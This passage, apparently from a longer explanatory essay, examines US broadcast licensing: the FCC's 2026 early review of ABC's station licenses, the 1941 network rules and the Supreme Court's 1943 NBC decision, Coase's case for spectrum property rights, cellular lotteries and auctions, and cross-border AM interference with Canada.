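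In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, ABC's late-night host, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Carr as saying "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." It also quotes him as saying there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead" if companies took no action on Kimmel. ABC and its owner, Disney, temporarily suspended the show, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Nexstar, which owned ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger, had already said it would stop carrying the show. Nexstar said the decision was its own, which may be true, but it would have said the same if it had acted out of fear.

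In March 2026, Carr responded to coverage of the war with Iran by warning stations broadcasting "hoaxes and news distortions" to correct course before their renewals came up or lose their licenses.

### The early review of ABC's stations

Television licenses now last eight years, and those of ABC's eight stations were not due to start expiring until December 2028 at the earliest. The FCC's *Order* (2026) of April 28 gave the company 30 days to apply to renew them all, between 2.5 and 5.2 years early. The FCC had not used its power to demand early renewal for more than half a century until the previous day, when it did so with a company named Bridge News. The order to ABC came a day after President Trump demanded that the network fire Kimmel over another joke.

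The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) gives a different reason for seeking early renewal. In March 2025 the commission began investigating whether Disney took race or sex into account in hiring, promotion and pay. It considered Disney's answers inadequate, and a long-standing rule let it call for early renewal when this was "essential" to an investigation. The motion also argues that the process would not silence anyone, because the stations could keep broadcasting during the review, any hearing and any appeal.

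WABC-TV replied that Disney had already produced more than 11,000 pages of documents and that a renewal application would give investigators only what they could already demand. It also said that the Communications Act bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than 30 days before a license expires. If so, the commission could not have granted the renewals for years, and until then could only have ruled against the stations or kept them waiting.

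The FCC's account has some support, since the discrimination inquiry began months before the first dispute over Kimmel. But it doesn't explain why the review also covered programs. The April order mentioned the stations' public-interest obligations "more broadly." In July, after ABC declined to broadcast a speech by Trump, Carr said this decision would count in the review too.

ABC says the review affected how it handled the July 16 address. It decided not to broadcast the speech live, but after weighing the risk of retaliation, it streamed the speech online, which it says it ordinarily would not have done. ABC was suing the FCC when it said this, and the concession was small. Smaller companies may have made larger concessions without telling anyone. The head of the National Association of Broadcasters said the early renewal order created "significant uncertainty for all broadcasters," according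 to TV Technology's *NAB Criticizes FCC for Ordering Early Renewal of ABC-Owned Stations*.

### Duties in return for free airwaves

On May 28, the deadline for ABC's applications, the FCC (2026) publicly reminded all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations and encouraged them to "review and modify" their operations. It argued that television stations accept these duties voluntarily, in exchange for free and exclusive use of a valuable public resource. An auction of television frequencies for wireless broadband raised $19.8 billion in 2017. Cable channels, newspapers and streaming services owe no such duties because the government does not shut out their competitors.

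The notice listed the possible consequences for a station that fell short, including fines, a short or conditional renewal, an early review and a formal hearing. It also said the FCC would apply the same test when an owner wanted to sell. Carr put the argument more simply in a television interview, saying broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people" (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

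The bargain of free channels in return for public duties is real and close to what Hazlett calls the social compact of 1927. The public could reasonably want something in return for channels worth billions. But many current owners bought their stations at market prices, so much of the value of the free channel went to the sellers. A fair exchange also requires both sides to know the terms. In May, the FCC listed some definite duties, such as keeping public files and offering equal opportunities to candidates, but it also claimed authority to judge whether programs met local needs. Nuechterlein suggests that Congress could replace the general standard with specific duties that favor no viewpoint, such as a minimum number of hours of local programs each week.

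The FCC relied repeatedly on *Red Lion* in the notice, although it had rejected the scarcity rationale in 1987. ITIF argues that the rationale was wrong from the start. Paper and ink are scarce too, and the FCC has since assigned other frequencies by auction and lottery without considering what anyone would say on them. Scarcity has also become less important to audiences. According to Nuechterlein, only about 15 percent of households with a television still receive programs over the air. The commission answers that television channels remain scarce for those who want to broadcast on them. That is true, but it is little evidence that the public lacks other sources of news.

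Jamison (2026), in *The Government Shouldn't License Speech*, calls the public-interest standard "elastic by design" and says politicians of both parties have tried to use it. In a letter to Representative Yvette Clarke, for example, Carr (2026) accused Democrats of pressing the FCC under President Biden to block the sale of a Spanish-language radio station and to hold up hundreds of routine renewals. He also complained that the FCC had kept a petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia pending because of what a separate cable channel had broadcast.

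The last example omits that the outgoing Democratic chairwoman dismissed the Fox petition in January 2025, along with complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Within days Carr revived the other three complaints but not the Fox petition. Even so, his accusations support the critics' case better than his own. If the previous commission did misuse the standard, as he says, the wording Congress chose did not prevent it, and the same wording now applies to him.

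### The injunction of November 2026

Disney sued in August, and on November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to halt the early review while the case continues. She also refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She found that Disney would probably prove the review was retaliation for speech. According to *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (Reason, 2026), she concluded that the threat of losing a license was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness," even though the stations were still on the air. The FCC called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said it expected to win in the end.

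Judge AliKhan relied heavily on officials' public statements. She found it was "no coincidence" that the order came the day after Trump's complaint about Kimmel (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). A chairman who asked for more documents without commenting publicly would leave much less evidence of his motives.

Nuechterlein therefore wants broadcasters to challenge the public-interest standard itself. He cites *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks for almost any reason. The newspaper could sue without waiting for a refusal, because a publisher who criticized the mayor and lost a permit could rarely have proved that the criticism was the reason. The Court has never applied that reasoning to broadcast licenses, and AliKhan's order left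 the standard in force.

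## Could the regulator restrain the largest networks?

On May 2, 1941, the FCC adopted rules against the contracts that tied most of the country's powerful stations to the two biggest networks, NBC and CBS. Licensing therefore did more than protect the companies already in broadcasting. Both networks sued, and in deciding the case the Supreme Court for the first time justified regulating broadcasters by the scarcity of channels.

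### Three companies, four networks

A network, or "chain," sent a program over leased telephone lines to many stations, which all broadcast it at once. In 1938 three companies ran four national networks. NBC, a subsidiary of RCA, had two, called Red and Blue. CBS had one, and so did the Mutual Broadcasting System, a cooperative founded in 1934 that the Chicago Tribune and the department-store company R. H. Macy largely controlled. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) gives their positions at the end of 1938:

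| Affiliation | Commercial stations | Share of full-time stations' nighttime power |
|---|---|---|
| NBC only | 135 | 51.4% |
| CBS only | 102 | 35.2% |
| Mutual only | 74 | 6.3% |
| Mutual and either NBC or CBS | 30 | 5.0% |
| No national network | 319 | 2.1% |

NBC and CBS had 50 of the 52 clear-channel stations. The other two, WGN in Chicago and WOR in Newark, were Mutual's owners.

Broadcasters sold about $101 million of airtime that year. Network sales by NBC and CBS accounted for 44 percent, and the 23 stations they owned or operated brought in another 7 percent from other programs. Mutual's network sales came to 2 percent. NBC and CBS kept 73 percent of their network revenue and paid the rest to their affiliates, but stations still had good reason to join. Those with a national network had a combined operating income of about $15 million, while the others lost a combined $149,000.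 Affiliation does not explain the whole gap, because the networks had chosen the strongest stations.

### How the contracts kept rivals out

CBS had barred its affiliates from joining other networks since 1927. NBC added a similar clause in 1936, after some of its stations began carrying Mutual's programs. In October 1939 Mutual had exclusive radio rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS affiliates. The two networks told their stations to honor their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC acknowledged in a footnote that Mutual had also refused the games to other stations in areas where it already had an affiliate.

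Exclusive contracts did so much damage because most cities had few stations. Of the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, fewer than 50 had three or more full-time stations. Once NBC had signed two stations in a city and CBS one, a fourth network often could find no station to sign. In Milwaukee, Toledo, Salt Lake City and Jacksonville, NBC's Red and Blue networks each had an outlet and Mutual had none.

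The contracts also bound a station for five years, while the network could leave on a year's notice. NBC had used one-year contracts until 1936. A vice president testified that with shorter commitments "we were exposing ourselves to our competition."

Even a station free to carry other networks could not promise them its best hours. NBC and CBS held options on their affiliates' time, which let them claim an hour for a sponsored program on 28 days' notice. CBS's options covered the whole broadcast day. NBC's usually covered eight and a half hours on weekdays, including the valuable period from 8 to 11 p.m. NBC's head of sales thought advertising needed at least 13 weeks to produce results, but a rival network or local advertiser using those hours could count on only four weeks. Mutual's general manager said the network had lost the Lucky Strike cigarette account because of this uncertainty.

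The networks did not need all the station time they held under option. In 1938 CBS used 39 percent of those hours on its main stations for sponsored programs. NBC used 58 percent on its main Red stations and 19 percent on its main Blue ones.

Affiliates had little freedom to refuse a sponsored network program. They could reject one that was contrary to the public interest, but NBC expected them to show that the replacement would serve the public better. A station that substituted a better-paying local program had to give NBC the extra revenue.

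Owning two networks, Red and Blue, gave NBC a further advantage. They shared studios, announcers and engineers, and NBC could move a station from one to the other without the station's consent. Red carried about three quarters of the sponsored programs. The FCC concluded that Blue served as "a buffer to protect the profitable Red against competition" because it occupied stations that another network could have used.

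NBC's best defense of exclusivity was that it spent heavily on unsponsored concerts, talks and special events, which helped its affiliates build an audience. Without exclusivity, a rival that supplied only sponsored programs could use that audience without having paid for it, and NBC would have less reason to keep spending. David Sarnoff, by then NBC's chairman, predicted that ending exclusivity would destroy "the American system of network broadcasting."

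The FCC replied that affiliates already carried some sponsored hours for free in exchange for the unsponsored programs. It also pointed out that NBC had supplied such programs for about ten years without an exclusivity clause. The first answer is convincing, but the second is weaker because for most of those years NBC had no rival like Mutual trying to buy a few hours on its stations.

### Reaching the networks through their stations

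The FCC licensed stations, but a network needed no license to sell advertising or send programs over telephone lines. The Communications Act allowed special regulations for stations "engaged in chain broadcasting," and the commission used its power over those stations to reach the networks. Nearly every rule in its order began "No license shall be granted."

The regulator had strong but indirect power over the networks through the stations' licenses. A station that signed a forbidden contract could not renew its license, and without a license a network affiliation was useless. No sensible owner would sign, so NBC and CBS would have to offer different terms. The penalty for a forbidden clause fell on the station, which was usually the weaker party to the contract.

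The order prohibited exclusive affiliation and limited contracts to one year. Networks could no longer make stations give up time already scheduled for other programs, and stations gained the right to refuse any program they reasonably thought unsuitable. A network could not stop another local station from taking a program its affiliate had turned down, or penalize an affiliate for selling its own airtime at lower rates. No station could affiliate with a company that ran two networks covering the same territory at the same time.

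NBC and CBS also held 18 station licenses themselves, which gave the commission direct power over them. It decided that a network should not own two stations in one area, or any station in a city with very few good ones. It did not bar networks from owning stations altogether. The commissioners said they might have done so if the question were new, but they and the Federal Radio Commission had approved most of the networks' station purchases and repeatedly renewed the licenses. This supports Hazlett's view of the earlier years, since regulators had helped create the dominance they now wanted to reduce.

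Two of the seven commissioners, T. A. M. Craven and Norman S. Case, dissented. In their *Additional Views* (1941), they predicted that "time brokers" serving local monopolies would replace competent national networks, and that nobody would take responsibility for unsponsored programs such as war reports. They thought the commission could correct abuses in individual license cases. The majority answered that if broadcasting could not survive competition, Congress should regulate it as a noncompetitive industry, with safeguards for listeners and advertisers (FCC).

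The commission heard 96 witnesses over 73 days before it issued the rules. In October 1941, after Mutual asked for changes, it allowed two-year contracts and let networks option up to three hours of a station's time in each of four parts of the day, with 56 days' notice, as long as the options did not shut out other networks. It also indefinitely suspended the rule against double networks. NBC and CBS sued on October 30.

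Some earlier critics of the licensing power took the FCC's side. Louis Caldwell, who had argued that closing Robert Shuler's station violated free speech, represented Mutual. Morris Ernst, who had called the 1926 radio bill a device for private profit, signed an American Civil Liberties Union brief supporting the rules.

### *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* on May 10, 1943, by five votes to two. The networks first argued that Congress had not given the FCC power over business contracts. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that the Act made the commission responsible for keeping signals apart, like a traffic officer, and also for "the composition of that traffic." Hoover had doubted in 1925 that one official should do both jobs, but Frankfurter found that Congress had given both to the commission.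 He also found that choosing who could broadcast in the public interest included considering whether stations' contracts left them free to serve that interest.

The networks also argued that the FCC had to wait for an antitrust conviction, because the Act let it refuse a license to a company that a court had convicted of an antitrust violation. The Court held that the FCC could not declare a company guilty of a violation, but could decide that the same conduct made a station a poor choice for a license. This greatly increased the commission's power over competition, since it could act without first proving a violation in court.

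Frankfurter then explained why the government could choose broadcasters when it could not choose newspaper publishers. He gave the scarcity rationale, that radio's "facilities are limited" and the spectrum did not have room for everyone who wanted to use it. As proof, he pointed to the disorder of 1926: "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

In *Oak Leaves* a court had kept a newcomer off an occupied channel without judging the stations' service, so the disorder did not show that an agency had to choose stations that way. Frankfurter did not consider either that alternative or a market in channels. Coase later objected to the scarcity rationale because nearly everything people want is scarce, but the Supreme Court relied on it again in *Red Lion*.

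Scarcity was a better argument for these rules than for government control of broadcasting in general. The FCC had said that it might tolerate restrictive contracts if every city could have a dozen comparable stations. In a city with only three or four, a few such contracts could keep new networks out. But regulators had caused some of that shortage themselves by creating the clear channels and never widening the band enough to fit many more stations.

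The networks' last argument was that the rules violated the First Amendment. Frankfurter replied that if this were so, every applicant refused a license would have lost a constitutional right. Since radio "inherently is not available to all," the government had to refuse some people, and nobody had a right to broadcast without a license. But he added that Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, and that a rule that did so would raise a very different question.

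Without that limit, the reply would have had the same weakness as the ruling against Shuler, because a shortage of channels does not justify every reason for refusing a license. The network rules stayed within the limit because they applied to a station regardless of its owner's beliefs. Cases like Shuler's were harder because officials had called his broadcasts sensational rather than openly objecting to his politics, and Frankfurter gave no test for distinguishing one kind of objection from the other.

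Justice Frank Murphy dissented, joined by Justice Owen Roberts. According to the Motion Picture Herald (1943), a film-industry trade paper, Murphy argued that the Act gave the FCC no authority over licensees' business practices. He did not object to the rules' aims, but he worried that the Court was giving the FCC power that Congress had not, over a medium that governments in Europe had used for propaganda. He had a reasonable point about the text, since Congress could have regulated network contracts directly. But the Act did authorize special rules for stations in networks, and under Murphy's reading the FCC could use that authority for little beyond engineering.

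The National Association of Broadcasters told members in its *NAB 1943 Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) that the ruling had given a government agency "complete control" of American radio. That was an exaggeration, because the Act still banned censorship and Frankfurter had ruled out choosing licensees by their views. But the association was right that the Court's reasoning applied to much more than network contracts. MTSU's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, an article in a First Amendment encyclopedia, calls the decision the cornerstone of later rules on program content, including the fairness doctrine.

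### From the Blue Network to ABC

In 1943 RCA sold the Blue Network for $8 million to Edward Noble, who had made his fortune in candy. The network became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC). An encyclopedia entry titled *Report on Chain Broadcasting* says the Supreme Court required the sale, but the Court had declined to rule on the double-network rule because the FCC had suspended it.

RCA still had strong reasons to sell. The FCC could revive the rule at any time, and after the May decision RCA had little hope of defeating it. The Justice Department had also brought an antitrust case against NBC and CBS in December 1941, with accusations much like the FCC's, and dropped it after the ruling. The two pressures overlapped so closely that nobody can say whether the antitrust case alone would have forced the sale. If it would have, the country could have had a separate Blue Network without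 giving its broadcasting regulator such broad power.

The sale is good evidence against the claim that licensing only protected incumbents. The FCC took on the two most powerful companies in the industry, spent five years on the investigation and the lawsuit, and won. NBC lost one of its two networks, though much less than half of its income, and ABC eventually became a strong third competitor in television.

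But the remedy came late, fifteen years after the assignments of 1928. By then NBC and CBS had signed the best stations and built national audiences. The sale also gave an existing network a new owner rather than adding a network, so the country still had four national networks. ABC trailed its two older rivals for many years.

The rules also let existing station owners keep their licenses. Affiliates gained bargaining power against NBC and CBS, and Mutual gained access to more of those stations, but Mutual and the affiliates were established companies too. The FCC did not reserve any channels for the colleges, churches and labor groups that had lost theirs, or charge station owners for the channels they held. Hazlett's account of a bargain with incumbents therefore holds only in part. The commission was willing to shift income from networks to stations, but it did not open the stations'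 market to newcomers.

The FCC justified the rules partly by warning that a few managers could decide what the country heard. Craven and Case shared that fear but thought the rules created a similar danger. They argued that having many independent owners would offer little protection if one agency held "power of life and death over the economic destinies of each licensee."

The record since then supports both sides. The FCC used its public-interest power to separate ABC from NBC, and in 2026 it used the same power to demand early renewal of ABC's licenses. The 1941 rules were much less open to abuse because they named the forbidden contract terms in advance and applied to every network, so a station could read its contract and know whether it complied. But the commission chose that approach itself, and neither the Act nor the Court's decision required it to keep using it.

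## Could property rights or auctions have replaced licensing by hearing?

After the network rules of 1941, the FCC still held a comparative hearing when several applicants wanted the same channel. It decided which of them would serve the public best and charged the winner nothing. In 1951 Leo Herzel, a student, proposed in the University of Chicago Law Review that the government instead define rights to frequencies and auction them. His article, *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation*, appeared while the FCC was choosing a technical standard for color television.

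Ronald Coase, who made the idea famous, at first assumed that Herzel had got it from Chicago's free-market economists. In a recollection that Hazlett quotes, Coase says it actually came from Abba Lerner's plan for a socialist economy that would use prices.

### Coase's argument

In his 1959 article on the FCC, Coase objected to the scarcity rationale, arguing that people usually ration scarce things by price, without asking officials to decide who deserves them.

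He then explained the disorder of 1926 differently, in a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*. Suppose one person could plant a crop on a piece of land, a second could build a house over the crop, and a third could knock down the house and park cars there. The result would be chaos, but "it would be wrong to blame this on private enterprise." The land would be useless because nobody had an exclusive right to it. Once such rights exist, anyone who wants the land has to pay its owner. The government still has to define the rights and settle disputes, but it no longer has to choose who uses the land.

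Coase saw interference as a conflict between two uses, each of which harms the other. Silencing one station to protect another takes away the first station's audience. He therefore wanted policy to get the most value out of the spectrum, even if some interference remained. He would also have let police forces, taxi companies, oil prospectors and broadcasters compete for the same frequency.

*Beyond Coase* (Yoo, 2012) divides the alternative to licensing by hearing into two proposals. The first is that the government auction licenses instead of awarding them after hearings. The second is that it stop dictating what each frequency is for and let owners trade the right to cause interference. The first can work without the second. When Coase presented his ideas to the FCC in 1959, a commissioner asked whether they were "a big joke," according to *The Anticommons in HD* (Hazlett, 2012).

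### Two stations and one channel

An invented example shows how the bargaining would work. Station A could earn $50,000 a year from a channel, and Station B could earn $80,000. If both used it, interference would ruin both broadcasts. Special antennas costing $30,000 a year would prevent the interference.

| Arrangement | Combined earnings per year |
|---|---|
| Both broadcast and interfere | $0 |
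| Only A broadcasts | $50,000 |
| Only B broadcasts | $80,000 |
| Both broadcast with the antennas | $100,000 |

If A owns the channel, B will offer to buy the antennas and pay A for its consent. If B owns it, A will buy the antennas, because it can spend $30,000 to earn $50,000. The stations reach the best arrangement either way, and ownership affects only how they split the $100,000. If the antennas cost $60,000, the best arrangement would be for B to broadcast alone. B would do so if it owned the channel, and would otherwise buy A out for between $50,000 and $80,000. Economists call this result the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, who first owns a right does not affect how people use the resource.

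Listeners make the problem harder. Suppose A also reaches 200,000 distant farm households at night. Each would pay 50 cents a year to keep the service, but A's advertisers pay nothing to reach them. B wants to broadcast at night from another state, which would earn it $80,000 but cover those households' reception with a whistle. Together, the households value the service at $100,000, more than B would earn, so B should stay silent.

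Bargaining would probably fail to produce that result. If A owned the channel nationwide, it would sell B permission for a small sum, because A earns nothing from the farms. If B had the right to broadcast, the households would have to pay B $80,000, or 40 cents each, to stay silent. If finding and billing each household cost another 15 cents, the total would be 55 cents per household, more than the service was worth to them. Each household could also refuse to pay and hope that the others would.

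Many stations sharing one channel create a similar problem. Suppose a newcomer would gain $80,000 and nine existing stations would each lose $5,000. The newcomer could compensate them all for $45,000, but each station can block the deal. If each holds out for $10,000, the newcomer would have to pay $90,000, which is more than it would gain, so it gives up.

Coase conceded that negotiation among large numbers of people could be so slow and difficult that it became "a practical impossibility" (quoted in Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, *Governing complex externalities*, 2023). He also admitted, as Yoo notes, that finding out who was causing interference might be expensive, and that only experience would show how serious these problems were.

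### Would ownership have worked in the 1920s?

In 1965, H. H. Goldin, an FCC official, used Coase's concession against him. He pointed out that weak signals could interfere hundreds of miles away and across national borders, and that any bargain would involve hundreds of license holders and millions of listeners. He agreed that the existing system was less than ideal but doubted that prices could replace it.

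Jackson (2023) argues in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s* that defenders of property rights overlook the limits of the period's equipment and how differently signals travel at the frequencies used then than in most of today's radio spectrum. He concludes that property rights would have produced more service in cities but much less in the countryside, and left consumers worse off overall. As the example of the farm households suggests, one reason could be that city audiences were worth more to advertisers.

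Two other specialists, Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser, also doubt that firm rights could work on the AM band. Kling quotes their view in *Problems with Spectrum Property Rights* that giving AM stations anything close to certain protection seems "impractical, if not impossible." A station could be sued over interference that happened only on rare nights when natural conditions carried its signal unusually far. Hatfield and Weiser see less difficulty in the frequencies that cell phones use.

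Hazlett replies that the trade in channels before July 1926 shows that first-come rights were already working. He also argues that defining rights is separate from deciding who gets them, just as the government can keep trespassers out of people's backyards without owning their houses.

That early trade depended on Hoover keeping newcomers out, and the *Oak Leaves* ruling protected one Chicago station from another. Neither shows that owners would have protected reception on a farm 400 miles from the nearest transmitter.

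But Hazlett's distinction limits how much Jackson's argument can prove. The commission could have auctioned its 40 clear channels of 1928 with the same limits on power and hours, and farms would have received the same coverage. The difficulty of managing interference is a reason for the government to design the channels and limit trading in interference, but not to give the channels away or choose their users by judging programs.

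In a 1928 auction, colleges that struggled to pay for hearings and telephone lines would not have outbid NBC. To keep them on the air, Congress would have had to reserve channels for them or give them money to bid.

### Hearings and lotteries

Hearings were the FCC's only method of choosing licensees until the early 1980s, and they were slow. In 1960 James Landis, a former Harvard Law School dean, reviewed the federal regulatory agencies for President-elect Kennedy and found the FCC incapable of "disposing within a reasonable period of time the business before it."

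Mobile phones were delayed for decades, according to Hazlett and colleagues. Bell Labs developed the basic idea of a cellular network from its research during the Second World War. In 1970 the FCC set aside 115 megahertz for such networks, but it soon cut this to 40 and did not issue most licenses until 1984 or later. Each delay protected existing users of the frequencies, and the Fraser Institute observes that established operators consistently opposed newcomers' requests.

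Cellular service finally gave the FCC too many licenses to award by hearing. The agency planned two licenses in each of 734 local markets, and it still had 1,408 to award after holding hearings for the first 30 markets. The FCC and the White House both asked Congress to permit auctions, but in 1981 Congress allowed only lotteries.

The FCC ran the cellular lotteries from 1984 to 1989. Entrants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a phone system, but specialist firms mass-produced the paperwork, and the commission received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each license. Hazlett puts the amount wasted on applying at $500 million to $1 billion, which works out at $1,250 to $2,500 per application. With a 1 in 280 chance of winning, a $2,000 entry is a reasonable gamble if the license is worth more than about $560,000, so people spend more on applying when licenses are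 worth more.

Lottery winners paid the government nothing for their licenses and could sell them to companies that wanted to run a network. Hazlett estimates that the Treasury lost several times what applicants spent, so winners and their buyers gained billions at the public's expense. One advantage of the lotteries over hearings was that a random draw gave officials no chance to favor an applicant.

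### Auctions since 1994

Congress finally authorized auctions in 1993, while looking for ways to reduce the budget deficit. The first began on July 25, 1994, and after 47 rounds bidders had offered $617 million for ten nationwide paging and messaging licenses.

The FCC used a new design, the simultaneous multiple-round auction. All the licenses are on sale at once, and everyone can see the bids. After each round the price rises on any license that more than one bidder wants, and the auction ends when nobody will bid higher on anything. A phone company that finds New York too expensive can switch to Chicago while Chicago is still for sale. The design works less well when licenses are worth more together than separately. A company might bid high for Boston because it expects to win New York too, then lose New York and be left with half a network. Some later auctions let companies bid on packages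 of licenses instead.

Winning bidders also don't always pay. In a 1996 auction, the FCC let small businesses pay in installments, and some of the winners declared bankruptcy instead of paying. In a 2014 auction, defaults and withdrawn bids left the government holding licenses that nobody used for the next 12 years, as the FCC (2026) acknowledged when it sold them.

By Hazlett and colleagues' count, auctions had raised more than $230 billion by 2023, not adjusted for inflation. Congress let the FCC's authority to hold auctions expire in March 2023 and restored it in July 2025, in a tax and spending law that also required the government to make another 800 MHz of spectrum available by 2034.

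*AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the first auction after the gap resold those unused licenses, under separate authority that Congress had granted while the general power was still expired. The auction ran from June 2 to June 23, 2026. Seven bidders bought 200 licenses for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Verizon spent $3.16 billion of that, nearly nine tenths, according to Inside Towers' *Big 3 Are Big Winners in Auction 113*.

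Verizon's success shows that an auction does not necessarily help newcomers. An established company may bid the most because it can serve the most customers, or because it will earn more by keeping the spectrum from a rival. Regulators cannot tell from the price which motive applies. The public does at least collect much of the economic rent that the government gave away through hearings and lotteries.

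The most valuable licenses now also follow part of Coase's second proposal. A television license in 1970 fixed the service, the technology, the transmitter's location and the business model, requiring the station to earn its revenue from advertising. A modern "flexible-use" license limits which frequencies the holder can use and where, but leaves most other choices to the holder. Hazlett and colleagues compare the car phones of 1946 to 1978 with the cellular networks of 1983 to 2015, and find that companies with flexible rights managed far more crowded and complicated networks than regulators had.

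This is good evidence that Goldin was too pessimistic about the price system in general. It is less relevant to AM radio, because cell phone signals fade within a few miles. A few national carriers also hold most of the mobile licenses, so bargaining with hundreds of owners is rarely necessary. Concentrated ownership makes bargaining easier, but Moss and Fein argue that many legislators in 1926 feared it in broadcasting.

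### Why broadcasters kept licenses they had not bought

The 1993 law allowed auctions only for services with paying subscribers, which excluded ordinary radio and television. It also exempted renewals in every service. Later law required auctions for most new licenses, including those for commercial broadcasting. Yoo lists an important exception, the first digital television licenses, which the FCC gave to existing stations in 1997. Noncommercial educational stations are also exempt.

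The free licenses were valuable. Hazlett reprints an estimate that the 492 stations on the better television channels received $847 million in rent in 1975 (in 1985 dollars), or about $1.7 million per station. The FCC charged broadcasters and other license holders fees in the early 1970s, but courts ruled that it lacked the authority and made it return the money. Congress refused to grant the authority.

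Hazlett thinks politicians wanted to keep the influence they had over programs through renewing free licenses. This would explain why Congress first allowed license auctions for phone companies, whose customers decide what to say on calls.

Lobbying by broadcasters could explain the same pattern, and the exemption for renewals fits that explanation better because it protected existing license holders of every kind, including those whose services had nothing to do with speech. Both explanations could be true, since broadcasters and leaders of the committees that oversaw the FCC all opposed auctions.

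Charging for renewals now would be less fair than it would have been in 1927, because many current owners paid market prices for their stations. An auction of new licenses avoids this problem because the government is the first seller.

### Wi-Fi and other unlicensed bands

The FCC also lets people use some frequencies without buying or applying for a license. Anyone can run a Wi-Fi router that meets the FCC's power limits and other technical rules. Nobody has an exclusive right to these frequencies, and users have to accept interference from their neighbors.

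This works because Wi-Fi signals are weak. Two routers at opposite ends of a street hardly affect each other, so thousands of households can use the same frequency in one city. On the AM band of the 1920s, even a 50-watt station could cause interference beyond its own state.

The Hudson Institute's *The Economic Value of Property Rights Concepts in Spectrum* treats unlicensed use as a natural test of whether exclusive rights are necessary. It finds that unlicensed spectrum has "large and rapidly growing value," though licensed spectrum is also enormously valuable. Some supporters of unlicensed use argue that modern technology removes any need for exclusive rights. Werbach (2003), in *Supercommons*, describes this argument as a newer challenge to both government control and private ownership.

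The stronger versions of this claim run into a physical limit. Yoo compares a shared band to a cocktail party, where each conversation is background noise to all the others. As the room fills, guests have to speak louder and more slowly, until nobody can communicate. Spread spectrum distributes a signal thinly over many frequencies, but Jackson, Pickholtz and Hatfield (2005) explain in *Spread Spectrum Is Good—But It Doesn’t Obsolete NBC v. US!* how such signals still interfere with one another.

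Unlicensed bands therefore need rules as much as licensed ones do, and someone must decide how much spectrum each gets. The American Interest's *Free the Spectrum* (2017) complains that this decision still depends on the FCC's judgment, which is informed by companies that want the frequencies. It describes an auction format that FCC economists developed in 2008, in which supporters of licensed and unlicensed use would bid against each other. But Wi-Fi users would have the same difficulty as the farm households, because each would benefit from a winning bid whether or not they had contributed to it. Router makers might bid on their behalf, but each would also prefer that a competitor paid.

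### What the government still has to decide

Even when price decides who gets a license, much work remains, as the next large auction shows. Bidding on 160 MHz in the Upper C-band will start on April 27, 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* that the satellite companies now using those frequencies put the cost of moving at $4.33 billion.

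Before anyone could bid, the FCC had to choose which frequencies to clear, how to divide them into licenses, and when the satellite companies would leave. Brome (2026), in *FCC Announces Upper C-Band Spectrum Auction*, notes that the winners will have to help pay for the move. The auction will also help replace older radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. These altimeters operate at slightly higher frequencies, and 5G signals could interfere with them.

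Phone companies and airlines could in principle have negotiated over the altimeters themselves, but there are many aircraft owners, any one of them could hold out, and a failed negotiation might endanger passengers who had no part in it. A government safety limit is much more practical, and it has to be in place before the auction so that bidders know what they are buying.

Yoo thinks such difficulties explain why the United States adopted Coase's first proposal much more fully than his second. The FCC considered replacing many of its restrictions on use with a general measure of how much interference a band could tolerate, but abandoned the idea as unworkable in 2007.

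An auction would have spared officials from comparing the merits of what applicants broadcast, the task that caused the most trouble in the cases of Brinkley, Shuler and the colleges. The commission would still have had to decide how far apart to put stations and how much power to allow them. An auction also could not have protected a buyer from interference from stations in Canada, Mexico or Cuba, whose governments were free to license the same frequency unless they had agreed not to.

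## Why did radio licensing need agreements between countries?

AM signals cross borders every night, but an American license protects its holder only from interference by stations subject to American law. Chicago is about 440 miles from Toronto, and Miami is less than 250 miles from Havana, both well within the night-time range of a high-power station. The Federal Radio Commission could move every other American station off a Chicago station's channel, but a new station in Ontario could still spoil the Chicago station's reception across several states. The commission could not fine the Canadian owner or revoke the Ontario station's license.

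### Six channels for Canada

Canada had the same problem on a larger scale, because the United States had so many more stations. In the mid-1920s Hoover's department informally agreed to keep American stations off six channels so that Canadian stations could use them. With no treaty or act of Congress to enforce it, the agreement depended on Hoover's doubtful power to hold stations to the wavelengths he chose.

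In December 1925, Zenith took a frequency of about 910 kHz for WJAZ, one of the six frequencies reserved for Canada. Radio Broadcast named WJAZ as the first station to disregard the "gentleman's agreement with Canada." Other stations followed after Zenith won in court. Canada could complain to Washington, but officials there no longer had a legal way to move the stations.

The United States could not reliably keep a promise to other countries about its transmitters until it had a law that controlled them. Once the Radio Act gave the commission the power to clear the channels, it soon did so.

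### The Washington conference of 1927

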